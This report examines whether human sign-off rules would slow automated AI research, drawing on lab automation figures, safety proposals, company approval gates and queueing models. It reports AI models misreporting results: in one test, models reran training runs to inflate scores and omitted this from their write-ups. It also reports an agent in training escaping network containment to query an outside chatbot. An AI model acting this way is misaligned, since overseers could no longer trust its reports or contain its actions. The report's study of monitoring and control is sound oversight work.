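# Would Mandatory Human Sign-off Slow Automated AI Research?

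## What is automated AI research, and what do people still do in it?

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to develop new AI systems. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, now leave most of their programming and a growing share of their experiments to AI agents. An agent is a language model that works on a computer by itself for a period of time, writing code, running it, reading the result and trying something else. The trend is usually called AI research and development (R&D) automation, and full automation means that the work no longer needs people.

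Automated AI research could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the next generation of AI, which then improves the one after. Anthropic uses the term more strictly, for a system that can design and develop its own successor entirely by itself, and says this has not happened yet, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*.

Several proposals would add human approval to this loop. A gate is a point at which work must stop until someone approves it. A sign-off rule requires a named person to approve a step before automated research may continue. Whether such a rule would slow the research depends first on what the work consists of and how much of it people still do.

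### From idea to release

A new model starts with ideas for changing the model's design, the data it learns from, or the way it learns. Someone turns an idea into code and tests it on a small model, which is cheap to train. Many ideas fail this test. The ones that pass go into a large training run, which can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

The first part of that run is pretraining. The explainer *Understanding AI* likens it to a big loop in which the computer goes through large amounts of internet text and on each pass slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Collecting and cleaning the text beforehand is also a large job. In post-training, the company then uses examples and rewards to make the model follow instructions, use tools and solve problems. Next, the company tests what the model can do and how safely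 it behaves, has its own staff use it, and finally releases it to the public.

A company's internal use of its models completes the feedback loop in AI research, because a model can start work on its successor before anyone outside the company has seen it. Outsiders can easily miss this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who observes that the companies' unreleased models are stronger than their public ones, and that the recent acceleration is visible only when the unreleased models are counted.

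Much of the day-to-day work in all these stages is more ordinary than the phrase "AI research" suggests. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes it as finding savings in complicated software, designing and testing training experiments, and building the interfaces through which people use a model, and argues that much of this is software engineering. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tries to list the tasks one by one. It has more than sixty in six categories, including watching a training run for trouble and getting it back on course.

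### How much of the work AI does

The highest reported figures for automation are in coding. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its programming agent Claude Code, Claude models wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that the company merged (accepted into its shared codebase). By May 2026 the share was above 80%, HotHardware reports, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The Decoder gives the share as over 90%. The evidence for other leading companies is testimony. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that most of the people he meets at frontier labs now code entirely through AI systems, and increasingly have those systems write the tests and check the code too. Clark is well placed to observe this, but his position at Anthropic means he is not a detached observer.

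Producing eight times as much code doesn't mean doing eight times as much research. The Decoder notes that Anthropic itself has said developers tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up. The company also judged Claude's code somewhat worse than its engineers' code in late 2025 and roughly as good in 2026.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into a tree of 542 items. Claude then examined how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader rated the degree of automation using a scale from Epoch AI.

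The scale runs from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works from end to end with little or no human involvement. Two of the levels in between matter here:

- **Level 3, "collaborates".** AI does large chunks of the task under close direction. A person still makes the decisions and fits the pieces together.
- **Level 4, "leads".** AI completes most of the task from a high-level request. A person supervises, corrects the course and approves the output.

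As of August 2026, Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or higher, but none had reached level 5.

These numbers may be unreliable, since Claude did the grading and Epoch AI calls its own ratings on the scale quite subjective. Level 4 also requires only that a person approve the output, so it covers both an engineer who spends a day on a result and one who glances at it and clicks "accept". For the quarter of the work that Claude leads, a sign-off rule that asked only for a person's approval of the output would therefore require what is already supposed to happen. It would restrict a company only when the company wanted to move a task up to level 5.

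Approving an output is also different from monitoring the agent as it produces it. At Anthropic, software does nearly all of the monitoring. One system checks agents' actions before they take effect, and in August 2026 it stopped about 0.002% of more than a billion actions, IT之家 reports. Another checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer.

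### How much faster the research goes

The most thorough outside study of how automation affects the pace of AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free use of their models, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

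METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR calls this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR says this drop may be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

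METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. It seems fairly safe to believe that the pace has picked up, but the estimate of how much rests largely on METR's judgement.

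Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just under a twofold speedup, though the company acknowledged that the true figure might be higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

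Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that such a doubling implies a far larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) A model's capability depends on both training compute and the algorithms that use it. If training compute grows no faster than before, all of the acceleration has to come from better algorithms. If each had supplied half of the earlier growth, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

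Better algorithms in turn take researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, which in a simple economic model (Cobb-Douglas) gives

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

If experiment compute stays the same, labour has to grow by the square of the desired speed-up, so a twofold to threefold speed-up takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates roughly 10 times as much. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

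Both numbers are uncertain, because the square comes from an assumption about how the inputs combine and the staff figure is the kind of self-report that tends to be too high. But even with quite different numbers, when one input gets ten times faster and another does not, the whole process speeds up by much less than ten times. Human approval can also be a slow input. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people's review of code has already become the constraint at Anthropic. The acceleration METR measured, whatever its exact size, happened while people were still directing the work and approving its results.

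### What AI does not yet do alone

The AI researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and they have been more or less right.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI in October, reports the clearest test so far. Owen and Bye asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours on GPUs, the chips that train AI, and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. That fell to 15% after a correction for slower training and for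 score gains that did not come from the method itself. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

The write-ups made the results look better than they were. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would make a useless method look better, and their transcripts show that they recognised this effect. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up. The researchers had to check every result themselves. A reviewer who saw only the write-up would have had little reason to refuse approval.

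Newer models, whose training data probably included the human method, did not fully match it either. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, while Claude Fable 5.1 started to implement it but gave up after several bad experiments. So implementing an idea can be a bottleneck, as well as coming up with one. The test has only one target, though, which its authors picked because it had worked. Many human attempts at a new training method also fail.

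In two case studies in Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute to work on the central question of an unpublished paper. The papers' own authors graded the output. The agents did all of the engineering without help, but Normal Tech concludes that they cannot yet do research this open-ended. Epoch AI also tried six recent models on tasks from its own work and found that none met the standard it expects of employees (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). At Anthropic, METR found that AI was not yet making highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers there spoke of "signs of life".

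It is hard to tell how long this will hold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Mowshowitz relates an extrapolation of Anthropic's index by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and nearly fully automates it by the end of that year, but this is based on very few data points. For now, people choose the goals, direct the agents and review their work, which is also how The State of AI describes the human share of the work at Anthropic.

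### Why the pace is in dispute

People who want to slow automated AI research fear that it will move too fast for anyone to follow. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* argues that such research could make it harder for humans to understand or control what happens next, and that each company has a reason to take people out of the work because the first to automate stands to gain a decisive advantage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The standard reply is that a company that stops alone only gives a rival the lead. Anthropic also makes this argument, and concludes that labs in several countries would have to slow down together, under terms that others can verify. Some opponents of a slowdown doubt that full automation is close, or object that delay would also harm people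 by postponing any good that later models could do in medicine or science.

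## What would a human sign-off rule require, and who has proposed one?

Requiring a person's approval is a milder measure than a general slowdown, because a company may work as fast as it can as long as a named person agrees at certain points. Its effect would depend on details that most proposals leave open. A rule that covered every action of every agent would nearly stop research, while one that only made an executive sign a form for a decision they already make once a year would not slow it.

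### What the rule has to settle

The smallest unit a sign-off rule could cover is a single action by an agent, such as running a command or editing a file. Anthropic's software checked more than a billion such actions in August 2026. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each and worked 160 hours a month could check 57,600, so Anthropic would need more than 17,000 reviewers to check them all. A workable rule about actions would have to cover only the consequential ones, and a person or software would have to identify them.

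Companies already have a procedure for code changes, in which a programmer submits a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) and a colleague reviews it before merging it. A sign-off rule for code changes would mostly stop companies from leaving this review to AI, a practice that Jack Clark of Anthropic describes as increasingly common at frontier labs.

A rule requiring human sign-off on experiments would need a cut-off, probably an amount of computing power, because some experiments take minutes on one chip and others take weeks on thousands. A company could then run ten experiments just below the cut-off and learn much of what one larger experiment would have taught it. Large training runs are easier to cover because a company starts few of them and plans each one well ahead.

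A rule could also require sign-off before a company uses a new model in AI research. This decision comes up only once or twice per model, but it closes the feedback loop by letting the model help develop its successor. If a rule required approval only for the next training run, the company's newest model could keep improving the code and data for that run while the company waited.

A sign-off rule would also have to specify who approves. The researcher who started the agents usually understands a request best, but also wants it approved. A board committee is more independent of the project, but it seldom meets and depends on what staff tell it. Outside evaluators need access to company secrets, and the company may redact what they publish, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment. A government agency could punish a company that went ahead without approval, but it would first have to hire people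 who understand frontier training, most of whom work for the labs.

A rule could require only a signature, or it could require the approver to read a summary, inspect the underlying results, or explain the decision in their own words. This choice matters especially when an AI system writes the request. In Owen and Bye's test, GPT-5.6 Sol left reruns out of its write-up, and only an inspection of the underlying records would have exposed them.

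The rule also has to specify what happens after a refusal. Otherwise, a researcher could change one line and ask again, or ask somebody else. The rule could require new evidence first, or send every repeat request back to the person who refused. It also has to specify what happens when nobody answers. If a request goes through after, say, two days without an answer, the approver has only a right to object, and an overworked approver can delay the work by at most two days. If the work has to wait for an answer, any backlog of requests delays the company's research.

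### Proposals from researchers

*Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023), a short talk by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, is one of the earliest proposals and requires the approver to know the most. Schulman suggested building AI systems that ask a person before taking any consequential action. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just press "Okay", and the AI might have to teach them the background and then quiz them.

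Schulman was thinking of AI-run companies in general. His examples of consequential actions are making a large transaction and firing an employee. In an AI lab, the equivalents might be starting a big training run or changing the software that monitors agents.

Schulman called the idea deeply flawed. He expected a lot of pressure to drop it because it would slow things down. He worried more that regulators would come under pressure to keep AI out of work it ought to do, and compared this to New York's subway, which still has conductors because their union lobbied for them. Schulman wanted the model itself to enforce the limit, which he called a leash, and he assumed that developers had mostly succeeded in making their models do what they intend. That assumption is a further difficulty for AI research, where a sign-off rule is partly a precaution in case they have not.

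Three months after the talk, some of the best-known scientists in the field, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, called for an international red line requiring human approval. They signed the statement from a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, as reported in Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. IDAIS brings together researchers from China and the West. The first red line in its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) bars AI systems from replicating or upgrading themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". This includes creating a new system of similar or greater ability, so the line covers training a successor.

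The words "and assistance" require more than a signature. If a company fully automated its research and an executive signed off each new model, it would have human approval but not human assistance. Read literally, the statement therefore rules out full automation, even with sign-off. Today's labs meet both conditions on almost any reading because people still choose the goals and direct the agents, so the red line would not slow them yet.

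IDAIS did not set out who should approve, how often, or on what evidence, but its signatories proposed more on enforcement. They wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and to make access to global markets depend on national rules that pass an international audit. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross a red line. The scientists also presented the list of red lines to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

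A year later, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) noted that the criteria for meaningful human approval still "remain unclear". The paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and its authors work at both Chinese and Western institutions. It does not supply those criteria, but it recommends four other measures, two for each of two thresholds.

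The first threshold is the point at which AI agents automate most of a lab's research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define this by a comparison: the lab would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. Anthropic has probably passed this point. If its staff's informal estimate of a twelvefold speed-up is even roughly right, giving up AI would cost far more than losing half the staff. By then, developers should

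- thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, and of why they believe them to be safe;
- have tools that detect agents misusing computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.

The second threshold is the point at which agents could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly (within a year, say), with little human help and less than 100 times the compute that frontier developers use for training. By then, developers should

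- rapidly tell their home governments about catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research;
- protect their critical software from theft, including theft by AI systems.

None of this is a sign-off rule, and Clymer and colleagues describe the thresholds as non-binding communication tools. But the first two measures indicate some of what such a rule would require. One refers to unauthorised training runs, which implies that somebody authorises the others. The other, the duty to understand, gives an approver specific things to examine, including training data, experimental code and the design of safety measures. The paper adds that developers should not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them. It also describes the danger of an agent falsifying the results of safety experiments. Meeting this standard would take an approver far longer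 than signing a form.

A Chinese proposal makes the amount of control depend on the amount of automation. It comes from a column in the newspaper Economic Observer, republished as 虎嗅网's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), and has no official standing. The column divides AI research systems into five grades:

1. Ordinary research assistance needs no extra limits.
2. Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal must run in isolation and keep logs.
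3. Systems that form their own hypotheses and change their own structure face limits on resources and compulsory outside tests.
4. Systems that do most of the development process need a special licence and continuous audits.
5. Full recursive self-improvement may not go ahead unsupervised, and every experiment needs a joint international evaluation.

Claude, which leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI R&D, would probably fall between the third and fourth grades.

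Four gates accompany the grades. A capability gate limits what a system may modify or research by itself, and a resource gate limits its access to key resources. An evaluation gate keeps one system from carrying out every stage of the loop, including judging its own results. A deployment gate requires people to approve all major changes. The column criticizes OpenAI's and Anthropic's own plans for starting from a model's capabilities and never breaking up the loop itself. Its proposal would restrict research even if the people at the deployment gate approved everything, because the other three gates do not depend on their judgement. The approvers' workload would depend on what counts as a major change.

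### Gates that companies already run

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's own checks between three stages: research, use by its own staff, and release to the public. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release.

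OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board committee provides oversight. The company's leaders, who are also responsible for keeping it ahead of its rivals, therefore have the final say.

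The move from research to staff use matters most for automated research. After that move, a model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. But OpenAI's staff can already use a model at a large scale inside the sealed research environment before the review. 日本時事新聞 mentions a set-up of 10,000 agents for the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids. The review therefore controls where a model may work, but a model could contribute to research before passing it.

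Inside its research environment, OpenAI relies on strict containment and monitoring, partly because, it says, training involves masses of actions that nobody reviews individually. It can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but somebody has to give the order. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the job for another two and a half hours. Unlike monitoring, a sign-off rule makes the work wait while a person decides whether to approve it.

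OpenAI has a partial gate for single actions. It generally expects employees who use Codex, its programming agent, to turn on Auto-Review, which flags actions that look risky and returns them to the user. Any rule about consequential actions would need a filter like this, but a person then sees only the actions the software flags.

The company has also shown what a refusal to sign off can look like. In August it suspended reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its newest model for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. After the September incident it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, while staff looked for the cause, repaired the fault and added two independent barriers. In that case, at least, the delay came from this work, since a signature alone would have taken minutes.

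Other developers have made comparable promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that such policies share, including conditions for halting development, set times for testing, and some internal and external oversight. Commitments to halt usually take effect when a test shows a dangerous capability, whereas a sign-off rule would apply every time, regardless of test results.

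In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI goes further and argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This would amount to a sign-off rule only if someone who read the documentation could stop the run. OpenAI would like the documents eventually to become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, but admits that AI models are hard to describe so rigorously.

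A later OpenAI proposal would have all frontier labs show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI has not settled where the first threshold lies or how a lab would pass the check.

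Outsiders are also getting closer to these decisions. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Anthropic has also begun to work with embedded evaluators. An assessment would amount to approval only if the company had to wait for it.

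### Existing law and the White House accord

The best-known legal requirement for human oversight of AI is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help the police. Providers must build these systems so that people can oversee them in use, which includes understanding their limits, overriding their output, stopping them, and staying aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The Article comes close to a sign-off rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must normally confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it.

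Article 14 does not apply to ordinary AI research inside a company, because the Act excludes research, testing and development on AI systems and models before they go on the market or into service. An agent that a lab has put into service for its own staff might fall outside that exclusion. Even then, Article 14 would not apply if the lab used the agent to design its next model, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include building AI models. It could apply if the lab used the agent to rank its employees' performance.

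Separate duties apply to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must assess and reduce serious risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets these duties and those of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It covers models that OpenAI has released, and internal use only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. OpenAI itself judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is, the company may approve a model for continued development and internal use, but must record its reasons, including foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. An approval with such conditions can lapse, which is useful for any sign-off rule because models change every few months.

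The most prominent US text of 2026 is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

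None of the four layers is an approval step. The wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* commits companies to monitor their models, check that the monitoring works and fix what does not. A company could do all this without pausing its agents. The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as a formal version of industry self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws. The accord does, however, provide people who could sign off, since a board committee that already receives the auditors' reports could also be given a veto.

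Amodei, who signed the accord, told reporters it was only "a start". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he outlines legislation with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, including a waiting period before a new model may help build the next one.

The table compares the main proposals and existing practices.

| Proposal or practice | What needs approval | Who approves | How often |
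|---|---|---|---|
| Schulman | Each consequential action by an AI system | A person who understands the action | Whenever such an action comes up |
| IDAIS | An AI system copying or improving itself, or creating one at least as capable | A human, not further specified | Not specified |
| Clymer and colleagues | No formal gate, though large training runs would need authorisation | The developer, by implication | Not specified |
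| 虎嗅网 | All major changes at deployment; a licence for systems that do most of the research | People at the gate; licensing body not specified | At each major change |
| OpenAI's stage reviews, as described by 日本時事新聞 | A model's move to staff use, then to public release | OpenAI, with oversight by a board committee | Twice for each released model |
| Training documentation proposed by OpenAI | Continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run | Not specified | At least once per run |
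| Shared checks in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* | Passing a capability threshold | Not specified | Once per threshold |
| White House accord, as summarised by Mascellino | Nothing; companies monitor and audit | Nobody | Never |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Acting on a remote biometric match; AI research is not covered | Two competent people | At each match |

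## How does an approval step slow research, and when does it not?

The proposals range from approval of every consequential action to one or two decisions per model. More frequent approvals will probably slow research more, but the delay also depends on what the answer is and how quickly it comes. A yearly decision can hold a company back for months if the answer is no, while an approval step every few hours causes almost no delay if somebody always says yes at once.

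### Waiting, rework and preparation

An approval step delays research in three ways. The work stops while someone waits for an answer. If the answer is no, they have to fix the problem and ask again. And because they expect a review, they spend time getting ready for it, by running extra checks, writing things up, or dropping an experiment that they doubt would pass. The average delay per request is therefore

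waiting time + (share of requests refused × time lost per refusal) + preparation time.

As an invented example, suppose reviewers take two hours to answer each request and refuse one in ten, each refusal adds 20 hours, and preparing a request takes one hour. The average delay is then 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 hours per request. Refusals add as much to that average as waiting does, although most requests pass.

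If reviewers start rubber-stamping, which means approving requests without an examination that could have led to refusal, nobody has to redo any work. Researchers soon notice that everything passes and stop preparing, except for any form the rule requires, which an AI system can fill in. They still have to wait, but only until someone notices the request and clicks, so a five-hour wait might become five minutes.

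Rework and preparation are also the parts of the delay most likely to make research safer, because they change what a company does, while waiting only postpones it. OpenAI's staff spent the company's eleven-day halt in September 2026 on repairs and new barriers. Waiting eleven days for an approver to return from holiday would cause the same delay without making the research safer.

### A worked example

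In this invented example, a company's agents run experiments day and night. Each experiment takes 6 hours, and the experiments in a project have to run one after another because each result determines the next experiment. A new rule requires approval before each experiment.

If each step takes 6 hours without approval, a 5-minute approval makes the project take 1.4% longer. If a request waits 16 hours on average, each step takes 22 hours and the project takes 3.7 times as long.

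An approval step can slow research even if the reviewer answers instantly, because an experiment that needs approval outside working hours has to wait. Suppose each experiment takes six hours and the reviewer works from nine to five on weekdays. An experiment approved at nine in the morning ends at three, and the next one starts at once and ends at nine in the evening, when nobody is there to approve another. The project completes ten experiments a week instead of 28, so it runs 2.8 times slower. Agents already work such hours. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI whose programming agents often spent six hours or more on a single task, frequently while the engineers were asleep. A company could recover nearly all of the lost time by paying someone to approve experiments at night and on weekends.

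With many projects, reviewers also run out of time. If the company has 200 projects that each need approval four times a day, reviewers receive 800 requests a day. Ten reviewers who work eight hours a day and spend half an hour on each request can properly examine 160 a day, which is their review capacity. Because no experiment may start without approval, the company's research falls to a fifth of its former pace. At any moment about 40 projects are running and 160 are waiting, and each request waits about a day.

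The company could restore its pace by hiring 40 more reviewers, if it can find that many people who understand the work. It could also have its ten current reviewers spend six minutes on each request instead of thirty. A person would still sign off on every experiment, at no extra cost, but the reviews would probably be less thorough.

Even then the reviewers would have no time to spare, and a queue forms well before that point because requests don't arrive evenly. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with one reviewer and random variation in both arrivals and review times, the average wait is four times the average review time when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and nineteen times when the reviewer is busy 95% of the time. Ten reviewers sharing a queue have shorter waits, but these also rise steeply as the reviewers approach full capacity.

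A shortage of reviewers slows research when agents need approval to continue, but in monitoring it leaves possible misbehaviour unexamined. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a hypothetical incident that sets off 5,000 alerts at a company where people can review about 50 a week, as they do at Anthropic. Clearing them would take about two years, though a company would presumably speed up in an emergency. The agents could carry on working in the meantime, whereas an approval step would make them wait.

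An approval step slows research much less when it is rarely needed. If the invented company develops a new model every 60 days and spends two days reviewing it before letting its agents use it, the review adds about 3% to the time each model takes.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl described a limit on how much faster a program can run on many processors when part of it has to run in sequence. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to work that people share with AI, with agents in place of processors and human thinking as the part that cannot be divided up. If AI can speed up a share p of the original working time, and makes that share N times faster, then

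total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N).

Suppose a project used to take 100 hours, and humans must still do ten hours of the work. If AI does the other 90 hours of work ten times faster, that part takes nine hours and the whole project takes 19, which makes it 5.3 times faster. If AI is a hundred times faster, the project takes 10.9 hours. Even if AI took no time, the ten human hours would remain, so the project can never be more than ten times faster.

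| Share of original time that stays human | AI's part 10 times faster | AI's part 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| One tenth | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| One hundredth | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The law helps explain how Claude could write most of Anthropic's merged code without, by the company's own account, doubling the pace of its research. If writing code originally took 40% of research time, for example, doing it instantly would make research only 1.7 times as fast.

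As AI gets faster, the hours people spend stay the same and make up a larger share of the total time. When AI is a hundred times faster, the ten human hours are 92% of the total. Pistillo and colleagues quote a similar figure from Anthropic, where Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. Even an infinitely fast Claude would shorten such a session by only a fifth, while removing the wait would make it five times faster. The 80% figure probably overstates how much research is held up, because an engineer can run several sessions at once, and an idle session delays little work if the engineer is busy with another.

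The law also shows why pressure to remove people should grow as research becomes more automated. Pistillo and colleagues argue that each further step towards full automation speeds up research more than the last. With very fast AI, cutting the human share of the work from 50% to 45% raises the maximum speed-up only from 2 to 2.2 times, while cutting it from 10% to 5% raises the maximum from 10 to 20 times.

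A sign-off rule requires a minimum amount of human time, which slows research by a larger proportion when everything else is faster. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if past returns to research held up and no other bottleneck emerged. At that pace, the invented company would develop a model in six days instead of 60, and the same two-day review would add a third to the development time instead of 3%.

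### When the wait costs little

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed job in which everything else stops during the human part. Companies can often arrange the work differently.

The simplest way to reduce the delay is to ask for approval less often. If a reviewer approves a plan for 20 experiments at once, a 16-hour wait comes up once in 120 hours of work, which slows the project by 13% instead of making it 3.7 times slower. The 200 projects would then send 40 requests a day in total, so the ten reviewers could spend an hour on each and still have half their time left. But if each result determines the next experiment, a reviewer who approves 20 in advance is approving only a general direction, and the agents choose most of the steps.

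Another option is to use a project's chips for other, already approved work while it waits for approval. *The Novelty Bottleneck* contrasts Amdahl's law with Gustafson's law, from 1988, which starts from the observation that people with more computing power tend to take on bigger jobs instead of finishing the same job sooner. Companies don't seem to be short of projects to run. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, employees working with its models come up with far more ideas than the company can pursue. Switching projects protects a company's total output better than it protects any single line of research, which still has to wait for each approval.

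A company can also keep working while it waits for an answer, and undo the work if the answer is no. Suppose again that an answer takes 16 hours, and that reviewers refuse one request in twenty. The company would lose at most 16 hours of work on each refused request, or an average of at most 48 minutes per request. A strict gate would forbid this, because working before approval leaves the reviewer with only a right to object.

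The OpenAI team described by Lopopolo went further. Its agents wrote all the code for a software product, about a million lines in five months. As the agents produced more, people's capacity to test the product became the bottleneck, so the team made human review of pull requests optional, passed almost all of the reviewing to other agents, and kept few checks that could block a merge. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can attend to, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive." The corrections still took up every Friday at first, until the team automated much of the cleanup.

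How far this applies to AI research depends on the mistake. A company can fix a bug in an internal product the next day. But if agents corrupt the data for a large training run, the company may lose months of computing, and if they weaken a safety test, the company may never find out. It is therefore risky to go ahead with large runs or give a new model more access without approval.

### Waiting for chips

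Approval doesn't slow research if it happens while the work would have been waiting anyway. Project planners call the longest chain of dependent steps the critical path, and only a delay on that path postpones the finish.

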